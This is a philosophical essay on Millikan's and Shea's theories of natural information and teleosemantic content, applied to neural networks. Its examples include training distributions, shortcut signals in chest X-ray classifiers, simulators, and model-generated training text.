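Shea's 2007 definition compared the probability of the signified when the sign occurs with its probability when the sign does not occur. The new definition compares it with the signified's overall probability. This makes no difference as long as the sign occurs sometimes but not always, because P(Gb) is then a weighted average of P(Gb | Fa) and P(Gb | not-Fa), so P(Gb | Fa) is greater than P(Gb) exactly when it is greater than P(Gb | not-Fa).

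On this definition, green-123 carries exploitable information about poison in meat, and also in leaves. It does not carry such information across meat and leaves taken together, even though it raises the probability of poison in both, because the correlation holds for a different reason in each.

Shea presents the definition as a modification of the one Millikan gave in 2000. Compared with her 2017 account, it differs on several points:

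| Condition | Millikan | Shea |
|---|---|---|
| What is related | Two states of affairs | One item's state and another item's state |
| Direction | The sign raises the probability | The sign raises or lowers the probability |
| Reason | The correlation continues for a reason, and the individual pairing holds for the same reason | One reason accounts for the correlation throughout the region |
| Individual case | What is signified must obtain | It need not obtain |
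| Where to count | On the paths of possible users | In any region through which the reason extends |

In 2007, Millikan complained that Shea's account left the domain open. In his later book, Shea deliberately leaves it open and does not try to define a unique reference class. A correlation may be strong in one region, weaker in a larger one and different in a third that overlaps with both, and there is exploitable information relative to each. We need to choose a region only when we want to explain or predict what a particular organism does.

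Shea explains how an organism came to respond to a sign by the strength of the correlation in the region where selection or learning established the response. He predicts whether the response will succeed by the strength in the region where the organism will act. If a cat grows up in the town and then moves to the plains, the strength is 98% for the explanation and 10% for the prediction. Millikan's appeal to the cat's path does not by itself separate these figures, because the path runs through both places. Shea's version seems better here because it keeps the correlation independent of the user, and because Shea specifies which region matters for which purpose.

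Shea's definition has a difficulty of its own, which is how to count reasons. Suppose that in each of two towns, dogs make 98 of every 100 barks. In one town a fence keeps the coyotes out, and in the other a disease has killed them. If dogs make d barks and coyotes make c, then

P(dog | bark) = d / (d + c).

The explanation for d is much the same in both towns, namely that people keep dogs and dogs bark. But c is low for a different, unrelated reason in each town. Someone who learns in the first town to take barks as signs of dogs and then moves to the second seems to be right partly for a shared reason and partly by luck. The definition does not settle whether this counts as one reason or two. This matters for any sign that could have more than one cause, because the correlation depends both on the connection between the sign and what it signifies and on whatever keeps the other causes rare.

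### Kinds of reason

Animals can pick up a correlation whether or not there is a reason for it. As Stegmann points out, learning and natural selection respond to the probabilities an animal encounters, not to the reasons for them. Scarantino and Piccinini accordingly allow that accidental correlations can carry information. Stegmann answers that an accidental correlation can enable an animal to make a prediction but arguably cannot justify it, because nothing makes the correlation likely to last. Different reasons make correlations likely to keep holding over different ranges of cases.

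Direct causation is the most familiar reason a correlation holds, and its direction matters. When the sign causes what it signifies, as black clouds cause rain, it makes little difference what caused the sign. But when the signified causes the sign, anything else that starts causing the sign can make the inference fail. In Shea's example, the number of rings in a tree shows its age. As with the petrol gauge, the rule extends to numbers the observer has never seen, but it would fail where trees grew two rings a year.

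Bar-On reports that Millikan regards a causal connection between sign and signified as neither necessary nor sufficient. The two may instead share a cause. For example, a drop in air pressure leads to both a falling barometer and a storm, though the barometer does not cause the storm. The barometer remains a good sign as long as air pressure controls its needle, but not if somebody moves the needle by hand.

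Common origins also explain much of the world's clumpiness. Members of what Millikan calls a historical kind, such as dogs or screwdrivers, resemble one another because they are causally connected and their surroundings stay much the same, so we can learn about one dog from another. But historical kinds change and can branch, so what holds for today's dogs may not hold for their distant descendants. Eternal kinds, such as water, quartz and glucose, cluster for reasons that do not depend on history. It seems to follow that correlations among their properties can carry over to a new sample even if it has no connection with earlier ones.

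Sometimes a single example is enough to learn about a whole kind. Bar-On describes what Millikan calls metacorrelations, which concern the features that tend to be uniform within each kind in a given category. A zoologist who knows that members of an animal species usually have the same number of legs can count the legs of one beetle and infer how many legs its species usually has.

Two things can also be correlated for a reason without either causing the other. Millikan's example, as Stegmann reports it, is a marine bacterium that finds water low in oxygen by following magnetic north. In the northern hemisphere, the earth's magnetic field points downwards as well as north, and deeper water tends to contain less oxygen. The correlation is dependable there because both the field and the layering of the water are stable. In the southern hemisphere, the field points upwards as well as north,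 so the same response would take the bacterium towards the surface.

A correlation can arise just from how cases are selected. Suppose one person in ten has a bad knee and, independently, one in ten has a bad back. Out of 1,000 people, 10 have both, 90 have only a bad knee, 90 have only a bad back and 810 have neither. A clinic admits everyone with either complaint and nobody else. Of its 190 patients, 100 have a bad knee, and only 10 of those also have a bad back. The other 90 patients all have a bad back. Within the clinic, having healthy knees is therefore a perfect sign of a bad back, though among all 1,000 people only 1 in 10 of those with healthy knees has a bad back.

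The clinic's admission rule does what we did by hand with the coin, but the clinic keeps applying its rule, so a doctor can learn the correlation from one group of patients and rely on it with the next. This appears to meet both Millikan's and Shea's conditions, with the clinic as the domain. If a clerk kept a diary of only the wet days with heads and the dry days with tails, heads would also become a sign of rain for its readers. A rule for choosing photographs for a collection could have the same effect. These correlations project only to new cases that have passed through the same filter.

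Conventional signs correlate with what they signify because people copy how others use them. Millikan calls a pattern of behaviour a convention when people hand it down to one another and a different pattern could have served the same function equally well. The correlation between a word and a kind of thing persists because it is useful, and its usefulness depends in turn on its persisting. Natural selection can also sustain a correlation, without imitation. Rabbits thump the ground when they sense danger, and the correlation between thumps and danger persists because it has helped rabbits survive.

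Kiritani applies Millikan's 2000 definition to proper names. Speakers copy a name from earlier speakers, and this copying connects each use to the person or thing named. Since the name was introduced, its uses in the community have referred to its bearer more often than uses of other words have. A use of the name therefore raises the probability that the speaker is referring to that bearer. The domain is the community.

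Such a domain need not be a geographical region. In blackjack, "Hit me!" is a request for a card, but elsewhere it can be a request to be struck. Bar-On explains that on Millikan's view these are two constructions, each with its own history of copying. Both could occur in the same room on the same evening. What someone has learned about one applies to later copies of it, and a listener may need context to tell them apart.

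### Invariance as a test

Statisticians can formally test part of what Millikan means by "for a reason". Stegmann notes that Scarantino and Piccinini sometimes call a correlation reliable when users can count on it in a range of future and counterfactual circumstances. A strong correlation may not be reliable in this sense, because it may hold in only a few circumstances. Statisticians can check part of the range of circumstances by comparing data from several environments.

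In 2016, Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen developed a method of this sort for finding causes. Let Y be the variable we want to predict and X a set of predictors. The set is invariant if

P(Y | X) is the same in every environment.

If the environments do not differ in how Y's direct causes produce Y, the complete set of those causes will be invariant. A set that is not invariant therefore cannot be the complete set. The method finds all the sets that pass the test for invariance and keeps the predictors they share.

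A small causal graph shows how this differs from Millikan's condition:

clouds → rain → wet pavement ← street washing

Suppose that 40% of days are cloudy, that it rains on half of these and on no others, and that rain always wets the pavement. It therefore rains on 20% of days. Street washing wets the pavement on 5% of dry days in a village and on 25% of dry days in a city. The probabilities are then as follows:

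| | Village | City |
|---|---|---|
| P(rain \| clouds) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P(rain \| wet pavement) | 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.83 | 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.5 |

Unlike clouds, wet pavement fails the test, because its correlation with rain is not invariant across the two places. But in the village, wet pavement is a stronger sign of rain than clouds are, and the correlation holds for a reason, since rain wets pavements and the villagers seldom wash their streets. Wet pavement therefore meets Millikan's condition within the village.

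A correlation can also be invariant without holding for a single reason. Suppose that 80% of green-123 meat is poisonous and so are 80% of green-123 leaves. The correlation passes a test that compares meat with leaves, but the two rates match by coincidence, so Shea's definition rules it out. We can't detect the coincidence from these two figures alone, but data from a third environment, such as mushrooms, might reveal it.

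Even when one thing directly causes another, the probability of the effect given the cause can differ from place to place. If the same clouds produced more rain in the mountains than on the coast, P(rain | clouds) would differ between the two. Clouds would still cause rain in both places, and each place could still be a domain in which clouds were a sign of rain.

The result also depends on which environments we compare, which is a new form of the reference class problem. If every street in the village is washed equally often, wet pavement passes the test when we compare streets and fails only when we add the city. A change in the probability shows that the comparison has crossed the edge of a domain, so the test is useful for locating that edge, but only with data from both sides. In records from the village alone, wet pavement could look as dependable as clouds, and it would predict rain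 better.

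## Can a training distribution be a domain in Millikan's sense?

A neural network's training data are much like records from the village alone. They contain many correlations but usually do not show how far each one extends. If the training distribution were the domain of all these correlations, a feature that goes with cats throughout training would carry information about cats within that distribution, and perhaps nowhere else.

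Teleosemantics explains what a representation is about by the function it serves, and philosophers have already applied it to artificial networks. Umeå University's talk announcement *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* mentions work by Shea, Buckner and Piccinini. But philosophers do not seem to have asked whether a training distribution is one of Millikan's domains, so we have to work out the answer from her definitions.

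The phrase "training distribution" can refer to at least four things:

- the finite dataset, which is the collection of examples that the engineers actually have;
- the idealised distribution P(x, y), from which they treat those examples as drawn;
- the processes in the world that produced the examples, such as people photographing and labelling their pets;
- the training environment, meaning everything that determines what reaches the network during training, including rules for selecting and altering examples, or a simulator that generates them.

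Millikan's account gives three tests for whether a training distribution is a domain. The correlations in it must hold for a reason. They must belong to actual history, since, as Bar-On reports, even the rules for reading a language rest on correlations between actual past signs and states of affairs. And the learner must encounter them, because Millikan looks for the correlations behind signs on the paths of the animals that use those signs.

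### Accidents in a finite dataset

Suppose that a dataset consists of ten photographs of cats and dogs, and that we check 10,000 irrelevant yes-or-no properties of each photograph, such as whether it has an odd number of pure white pixels. If each property is as random as a coin toss, the probability that "yes" goes with "cat" and "no" with "dog" in all ten photographs is

(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024.

Since 10,000 / 1,024 ≈ 9.8, about ten of the properties will match every label. On an eleventh photograph, each of them has an even chance of not matching the label. So a correlation that holds throughout the dataset is not enough to make the dataset a domain.

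Collecting more data makes chance matches rarer. With m random properties and n photographs, the expected number of properties that match every label is m/2^n, which is about 0.01 for 10,000 properties and 20 photographs. Weaker coincidences take more data to eliminate. In 1,000 photographs, the best-matching of 10,000 random properties would still match about 56% of the labels, and a large network can combine many weak coincidences to fit its training examples.

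But engineers usually pass the same examples through a network many times. If the ten photographs go through 100 times, each lucky property matches the label in 1,000 presentations, and there is now a reason for the match to continue, since the files don't change. The property arguably becomes a locally recurrent sign in a domain consisting of presentations of those ten files, much like the clerk's diary of wet days with heads and dry days with tails. A network that relies on such signs has memorised its examples, and the domain ends when training does.

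Millikan proposed in 2013 that the relevant class consists of the cases an animal or its species has sampled. This only specifies which cases to count, and she still requires a reason for the pattern to repeat. For any correlation that will be useful on new photographs, that reason has to come from outside the dataset. The proposal therefore favours the dataset less than it may seem to.

### The idealised distribution

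Statisticians use P(x, y) partly to separate coincidences from patterns that will continue. Under P, the number of white pixels is odd for half the cats and half the dogs, so the dataset's chance matches disappear. But P only assigns probabilities, even if it seems to improve on the dataset. It can specify that pointed ears go with the label "cat" 90% of the time, but it doesn't include anything that would make this so. It can also assign the same probability to poison in green-123 meat and in green-123 leaves, although the reasons for the poison are unrelated.

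P is also not part of history. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), which asks how the internal states of language models could be about the world, philosophers widely regard two natural relations as central to meaning: the causal-informational relation between correlated states of the world, and a historical relation that involves selection or learning. P is a mathematical function, so it does not cause anything, and nobody selected or learned from P itself, only from samples.

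The samples also do not determine a single P. Suppose that engineers download 50,000 pet photographs that people uploaded to one website in 2012. These are a sample of that year's uploads, and a less representative sample of everything on the site and of pet photographs in general. Each of these populations has its own probabilities, and nothing in the 50,000 files determines which population to use, so the reference class problem arises again. The engineers could settle it by explaining how they would collect the next photograph, but they would then be describing a process in the world.

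### The processes behind the data and the training environment

In a review of *Varieties of Meaning*, Shea explains that, for Millikan, the domain of a natural sign is wherever the reason for the correlation persists. A child can recognise its mother by her face because faces change little, so the correlation still holds a year later. The child doesn't need to know where the domain ends, as long as it mostly lives inside it.

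Shea also mentions the alternative of counting whichever signs the consumer (the mechanism that uses the sign) is inclined to act on. He thinks this would require tricky judgements about what the consumer would do in other circumstances. For an image classifier, it would exclude hardly any images, because the network produces an output for any image of the right size, including random static.

If a correlation's domain extends as far as the reason for the correlation, then correlations in the same dataset, and so in the same P(x, y), can have different domains. Suppose one contributor to the pet website uploads only cats and stamps every photograph with a logo. Pointed ears go with cats because of how cats develop, so the domain of that correlation includes cats nobody has photographed. The logo goes with cats because of one person's habits, so the domain of that correlation is that person's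 uploads.

The network has access to the cats and the contributor only through files. This need not rule out contact with them, because Millikan allows one sign to be a sign of another. The photograph is a sign of the cat, and the feature is a sign of something in the photograph. This chain of signs holds as long as the camera and the storage work as usual.

Engineers also alter examples on the way to the network. For instance, they may flip half of the images at random so that the network learns to recognise things facing either way. Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 has internal organs arranged in mirror image. In ordinary chest X-rays, a heart on the unusual side is a very strong sign of this condition. After random flipping, half of all the images show the heart on that side, and the probability that such an image comes from a person with mirrored organs is

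(0.0001 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.0001,

which is no higher than for anyone else. The network can no longer learn from the heart's position what a doctor in the hospital could, unless it notices that the lettering on the image is reversed as well. The training environment can therefore remove a correlation that exists in the world, and it can also add one.

The four candidates do differently on the three tests:

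| Candidate | Reason for the correlations | Place in history | Contact with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite dataset | None for the accidental ones | Yes | Direct |
| Idealised distribution | Gives probabilities without reasons | No | Only through samples |
| Processes behind the data | Yes, but different reasons for different correlations | Yes | Through the files |
| Training environment | Yes, including rules that engineers chose | Yes | Direct |

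### Hospital markings as signs of pneumonia

Some correlations in training data hold for a reason that has more to do with how people collected the data than with what they wanted the network to learn. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied one such case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They wanted to know whether networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays at one hospital would also work at others.

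They gathered 158,323 front-view X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labeled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai but only 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They tested all three on images from patients left out of training, and used the Indiana images only for testing.

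They measured performance by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
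| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test images, but within each hospital it did only about as well as the network trained there alone. Its advantage must therefore have come mostly from comparisons between patients at different hospitals, for which information about an image's hospital is useful.

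Zech and colleagues checked how far this knowledge could go by ranking the pooled images by hospital alone, without looking at the lungs, and obtained an AUC of 0.861. The overall pneumonia rates show why. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test set should come from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays from NIH. If we pick one X-ray of each sort, the hospitals put them in the right order about 73% of the time. About 25% of the time both come from the same hospital, which leaves a coin toss:

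0.730 + 0.5 × 0.253 ≈ 0.86.

The hospital is easy to identify from the images. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side, but removing it would not have hidden the hospital. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough on their own to identify NIH with at least 95% confidence.

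To test whether networks exploit such clues, the researchers built new training sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had just 39 pneumonia cases, so that fall could be partly due to chance, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is much too large to be explained by chance.

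The correlation between hospital and pneumonia differs from the lucky properties of the ten photographs because it continued into new cases. The researchers tested only on images that the networks had not seen in training, where a coincidence in the training images would not have helped. One reason for the correlation is that most Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Another is that the hospitals labelled images differently, with Mount Sinai counting an X-ray as positive if the radiologist had explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

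### Are the markings genuine local information?

About 10.3% of the images pooled from the two hospitals have a pneumonia label, compared with 34.2% of those with Mount Sinai's markings. The markings raise the probability of a pneumonia label partly because Mount Sinai X-rays so many very ill inpatients. If one of these inpatients has pneumonia, the markings and the disease occur together for the same reason as in the wider correlation. Since Millikan sets no minimum strength, the markings seem to meet her definition of locally recurrent natural information, even though their strength is at most about 0.34.

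The domain is odd, though, because the correlation exists only where images from both hospitals are mixed. Mount Sinai alone can't be the domain, since every image there comes from Mount Sinai and a mark of the hospital can't distinguish patients with pneumonia from those without it. In the artificial training set with a 9.9% pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai, the hospital's markings nearly doubled the probability of pneumonia. In another set, the researchers reversed the rates, and the same markings reduced the probability from 5% to 0.1%. Neither the hospitals nor the markings had changed, so the rule for choosing patients must partly explain the correlation.

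A correlation can be natural information even though researchers made it. Millikan's test is whether the correlation continues for a reason, and this one does for as long as somebody mixes images from the two hospitals in the same way. The admission rule of the clinic for knees and backs also created a correlation that a doctor could rely on, and people sustain the correlations behind conventional signs too.

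A more serious difficulty is that the y in P(x, y) is a label, which can be wrong. If a radiologist wrote that pneumonia was possible and the patient turned out not to have it, the image may still have a positive label. To the extent that Mount Sinai's high rate reflects this generous labelling, its markings are signs of how people there label images rather than of disease. One cannot tell the two apart from the training data alone.

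Mount Sinai's own images contain further signs, with smaller domains. Pneumonia was more common among inpatients with portable X-rays than in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%), and a network correctly distinguished the two departments in all 6,254 test images. The researchers later found that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and the system stored the emergency department's images with black and white inverted. A doctor who works only at Mount Sinai could learn to use the correlation between these differences and pneumonia, but it would disappear if the hospital bought the same scanners for both departments.

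A sign can also have a very large domain and still be of little use. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a tube in an X-ray is a good sign of a collapsed lung in almost any hospital. But as Zech and colleagues point out, a network that relies on tubes might miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

If signs like the markings have narrow domains, preventing a network from using them should help it outside those domains. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) provides some evidence for this. The researchers trained a pneumonia classifier whose predictions did not depend on whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. Staff usually choose the direction according to whether the patient can stand, so it can be a sign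 of how ill the patient is. This classifier did better than an ordinary one on images from other hospitals.

Domains can also be limited in time. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* reports that a network for distinguishing patients with COVID-19 from others had an AUC of 0.76 on its original test set of standard chest X-rays but 0.67 on a larger, more recent one. The researchers considered vaccination, severity and the patients' ages as well as the dates of the images, so time may not be the only cause of the drop.

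### Text as a mixture of domains

Language models learn from text, which adds a link to the chain of signs, since Millikan counts a true sentence as a natural sign if it came about in the Normal way. Her term "Normal" refers to the conditions under which a mechanism did what it was selected for, whether or not those conditions are common. So a speaker's "It is raining" can be a sign of rain, much as the sound of drops on a roof is.

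The same words can have more than one domain, as "Hit me!" does inside and outside blackjack. A listener has to tell which one applies. *Is verbal understanding an extended form of perception?*, a critical discussion of Millikan's view, doubts that listeners can always identify the domain without considering what the speaker has in mind. For example, someone in Paris who says "It is raining" on the telephone may be talking about Chicago.

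A body of training text gathers sentences from many such domains and often leaves out who wrote them, when and where. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it contains "It is raining" 1,000 times, 600 of them in weather diaries, where 570 are true, and 400 in novels. In the diaries, the sentence goes with rain 95% of the time. In the novels there is no actual rain for it to be a sign of, so the figure for the whole collection is 57%. The diaries correspond roughly to the east wood, and the whole collection to the two woods together.

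But a language model trains only on the words. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies Millikan's kind of theory to word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents words, and argues that embeddings describe the contexts in which words appear. For example, "rain" tends to occur near "umbrella". This correlation is likely to hold in both the diaries and the novels, because characters in novels also carry umbrellas. The line between diaries and novels therefore matters a great deal if a feature is supposed to carry information about the weather, but much less if it carries information about nearby words.

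Linguistic domains may also not be well defined. *Millikan, meaning and minimalism* points out that Millikan explains linguistic signs, their functions and their domains in terms of one another, and questions whether we can identify any of them independently. In principle we could do so by tracing the history of copying, but that history may be impossible to recover for a sentence scraped from the web.

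### Simulators

In a simulator, people stipulate the regularities. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes a simple example of learning from such regularities, a language model called Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues trained it on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without describing the board or the rules. They then trained probes, small classifiers that take a network's activations as input, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

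Goldstein and Levinstein take such results as evidence that activations carry information, which they explain in terms of probability. It is easy to add a domain here, the set of move lists that follow the rules of Othello. The rules determine the board after every move, so given a list of moves, the probability of each square's colour is 1. Dretske's strict standard, which Millikan thought signs in nature seldom meet, is therefore easy to meet in a game. In a variant where captured discs did not change colour, the same list would correspond to a different board, so games of that variant would fall outside the domain.

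Othello's rules are the same wherever people play Othello, but a driving simulator is supposed to prepare a network for real roads. Suppose that a programmer calculates a car's braking distance from the standard formula

d = v² / (2μg),

where v is the speed, μ is the grip of the road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 20 metres per second with μ = 0.7, the car stops in about 29 metres. In the simulator, speed correlates with braking distance because of a line of code, whereas on a real road it does so because of friction. This looks like Shea's green-123, where one correlation holds for two unrelated reasons.

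The reasons are related, though, because the programmer chose the formula to match how real cars behave. If real cars braked differently, the code would probably be different too. So it seems fair to treat the simulator and dry roads as a single domain for this correlation, connected by copying. By contrast, the uniform roadside texture in the game engine that trained the roadside detector was a good sign of a roadside within the engine, but for a reason that had nothing to do with real roadsides.

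A simulator reproduces only the conditions its programmer copied into it. If it has only dry roads, μ is always 0.7, and a network can learn to predict braking distance from speed alone. On a wet road with μ = 0.4, the same car needs about 51 metres.

### Text written by other models

Engineers also train language models on text that other models wrote. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that such text can be meaningful on Millikan's theory. Training text is a history of people using words for particular purposes. Grindrod thinks a language model learns enough about those purposes that they help explain why it produces a word now. Its output then belongs to the same lineage as human speech. By contrast, when an ant happens to trace a sentence in the sand, the purposes of the words do not explain the marks.

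Belonging to this lineage would give a sentence intentional content, but would not by itself make it a natural sign. Suppose a model writes "It rained in Oslo on Tuesday". If the model is passing on a weather report, the sentence can be connected to the rain through that report. If the model wrote it only because it sounded plausible, the sentence is true by luck at best, and a second model that trains on it gets no information about Oslo.

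Grindrod borrows a distinction from the philosopher Gareth Evans between the producers of a naming practice, who deal directly with the thing named, and its consumers, who rely on what the producers have passed on. Grindrod regards language models as consumers. This fits a model that has only text, but a model connected to a rain gauge could produce reports of rain that no human had noticed, and those reports could themselves be natural signs of rain.

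Model-written text is also less helpful than its quantity suggests, much as extra tracks add little for a fox that cannot tell which wood it is in. If one model is wrong about the weather 10% of the time and words the same report in three ways, the chance that all three versions are wrong is still 10%. For three independent reporters with the same error rate, it would be 0.1%. Thousands of sentences in a dataset may agree only because the same model wrote them. Their agreement is then local information about that model.

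### One domain, none or many

The argument for treating the training distribution as a domain is that Millikan and Shea require little of one. For Shea, a region can be any set of cases throughout which the correlation holds for a single reason. A standing procedure for collecting examples can provide such a reason, as the clinic's admission rule did, and it determines every example used to train the network. Testing on new examples from the same procedure shows whether a correlation continues. By this standard, the pooled X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai are a domain, and the AUC of 0.931 is good evidence of how well the signs work there.

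But animals usually go on living where they learned, whereas a network in use may never again receive an example from its training distribution. The distribution also includes correlations that hold for different reasons. If the whole distribution is the domain of every feature, then a chest tube, a metal token and a white patch in the lung all have the same domain, although they stop being signs in very different places. And if the distribution is only a mathematical function, it cannot explain why any of them is a sign.

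Both arguments seem partly right, and one can accept both by locating the domains in the processes behind the data. These processes include the engineers' choices, such as mixing two hospitals or flipping images. Each correlation then has a domain that extends as far as the reason for it holds, and the training distribution is a sample from many overlapping domains. White patches go with pneumonia because infected lungs fill with fluid, which happens in Indiana as well as in New York. The metal token goes with pneumonia only where someone has mixed the right hospitals. The lucky properties of the ten photographs have no domain beyond those files.

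This answer's drawback is that it depends on reasons the engineers may not know. Zech and colleagues had all the images, and their network separated the two Mount Sinai departments perfectly, but they noticed the inverted colours only when they looked through the images by hand.

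## Is a feature's content fixed by the information it carries or by how the network uses it?

A feature that carries information about one thing usually carries information about many others. In the classifier for cats and dogs, when the pointed-ear feature is active, it is more likely that the image contains pointed ears, that the animal is a cat, that the label is "cat" and that the owner has a litter tray. Each of these correlations holds for a reason and has its own domain. But the correlations alone don't show which of these things, if any, the feature represents.

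Suppose a husky's pointed ears activate the feature and the network answers "cat". On Millikan's account, this activation carries no natural information that there is a cat, so the feature can be mistaken only if it also has intentional content.

### Why carrying information is not a function

One way to get from information to content is to say that the feature's function is to carry information about cats, and that it sometimes fails to do so. Dretske adopted a view of this kind in the 1980s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, he held that a state represents what selection or learning recruited it to indicate.

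Millikan argued in 2004 that no system can have the function of producing states that carry correlational information. A function, for her, is an effect that explains why selection favoured things of a certain type. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it. Whether a state carries information depends instead on how it came about and on what accompanies other states of its type. Millikan's visual system can respond to red but can't make anyone else's do so, which means it can't have the function of maintaining the general correlation between such responses and red things. When it works properly, its states do carry natural information, but producing such states is not its function, just as making a thumping sound is not the function of a healthy heart.

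The same seems true of a network. Its earlier layers turn pixels into activations, but the strength of the correlation between the feature and cats depends partly on how many huskies people photograph, which those layers don't influence.

### Producer, consumer and mapping rule

Millikan explains a representation's content by the cooperation between a producer, which makes the representation, and a consumer, which responds to it. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*, illustrates this with the white-browed scrubwren, a bird that trills when a predator approaches. The caller is the producer, and the birds that flee are the consumers. Fleeing helped earlier scrubwrens only when there was danger and otherwise wasted time and energy, so the trill represents danger. A false alarm still represents danger, although it carries no natural information about a predator.

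Some representations are entirely new. A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the other bees fly where the dance directs them. A dance may combine an angle and a length that no bee has produced before, so selection cannot have favoured that particular dance. It favoured a mechanism that follows a mapping rule:

a dance at angle θ to the vertical with n waggles → nectar at angle θ to the sun, at the distance that goes with n.

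*Naturalizing Intentionality* (2014) compares this with representation in mathematics, where one structure represents another if its elements and relations map one-to-one onto the other's. Many such mappings are usually possible. On Millikan's theory, the relevant mapping is the one that explains how consumers succeeded in the past.

Millikan finds it by giving what she calls a Normal explanation of that success. This is the least detailed explanation that starts from the structure of the mechanism, adds the conditions in which it historically performed its function, and deduces the performance from these and the laws of nature (quoted by Martínez in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*). The conditions have to be as uniform as possible across the historical cases, but they can be rare. For example, sperm need an egg to perform their function, and few ever reach one.

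Producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal. A frog's visual system fires when something small and dark moves past, and the frog snaps at it. Snapping fed earlier frogs only when the object was food, so Millikan takes the firing to represent frog food. Oxygen and gravity were also present then, but she excludes them because they don't explain the success of the systems that use the representation.

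### Does success need information?

People often explain an animal's success by saying that it represented its surroundings correctly. Such explanations may be empty if a representation's content is whatever condition made past behaviour succeed. Peter Godfrey-Smith raised this worry in 1996, and Shea developed it in 2007. Shea compared these explanations to that of a doctor in Molière, who says a drug sends people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means that it sends people to sleep.

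Shea grants that truth explains something even on Millikan's theory. It rules out that the animal succeeded by luck or because another animal helped. But he considers this explanation thin, because it only places the present success in a pattern of earlier ones without explaining the pattern. His remedy, which he calls infotel-semantics, keeps the producer, the consumer and the success condition and adds two requirements:

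- representations of the type carry correlational information about the condition, as Shea defines it;
- the fact that they carried this information helps to explain, in evolutionary terms, why the system exists.

Since correlation is not defined in terms of success, Shea thinks that adding it allows true representations to explain success without circularity.

In her reply, Millikan argues that a representation's truth can explain why the behaviour it motivates succeeds, without reference to natural information. She uses locally recurrent information instead to explain what simple representational systems take as input.

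The fox in the east wood shows the difference between explaining why a chase succeeds and explaining how the fox came to represent the quail's position correctly. When the fox follows a track and catches a quail, the chase succeeds because there is a quail where the fox represents one, and because the fox's legs and jaws work as they did when its ancestors hunted. This explanation would hold even if the fox had represented the quail's position correctly by luck. How the fox came to be right depends on the connection between this track and a quail, which Shea's correlational information does not require.

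Artiga doubts that Shea's remedy would work even if Millikan's theory were circular, because a signal carries correlational information about so many things. The low calls of fin whales correlate with the breeding season, the presence of a male, migration and the absence of sea ice. A signal can even correlate with something that would make the response fail. Male *Photinus* fireflies fly towards the flashes of females of their own species, but a predatory firefly imitates those flashes and eats the males that come. The flash makes both a mate and a predator more likely, so it is hard to see how correlation could explain why an approach succeeds.

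A further difficulty is that true and false representations of the same type carry the same correlational information. Shea could say that only the true ones carry it, but his theory makes carrying information a condition of having content. A false representation would then have no content, so it could not be false. Millikan can restrict natural information to true signs because she doesn't make it a condition of content.

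Artiga also objects that a bee's dance may be both new and false. Such a dance has never coincided with nectar in the place it specifies, so on Shea's account it seems to have no content. A defender of Shea could measure the correlation across the whole family of dances, since the angle of a dance usually matches the direction of the nectar. Shea's account would need the same change to apply to networks, because a feature's activation can take so many values that an exact value may never recur.

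Artiga's own answer to the charge of circularity is that content depends only on past success. He compares this with biologists' distinction between a trait that is adaptive, which helps its bearers now, and an adaptation, which exists because it helped their ancestors. Elephants' tusks are an adaptation, but ivory hunting means they are no longer adaptive. Calling tusks an adaptation assumes nothing about their effects today, so it can help to explain those effects. Shea had anticipated this answer and thought that defining content by past success made the explanation no more substantial.

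Past success can explain the fox's next meal only if something links the past to the present. The link seems to be that quail are still nourishing and foxes still digest them, neither of which depends on how tracks correlate with quail. This supports Millikan's claim that truth can explain success without information. Natural information is still needed to explain why foxes get things right often enough to survive.

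### Whether local information makes content determinate

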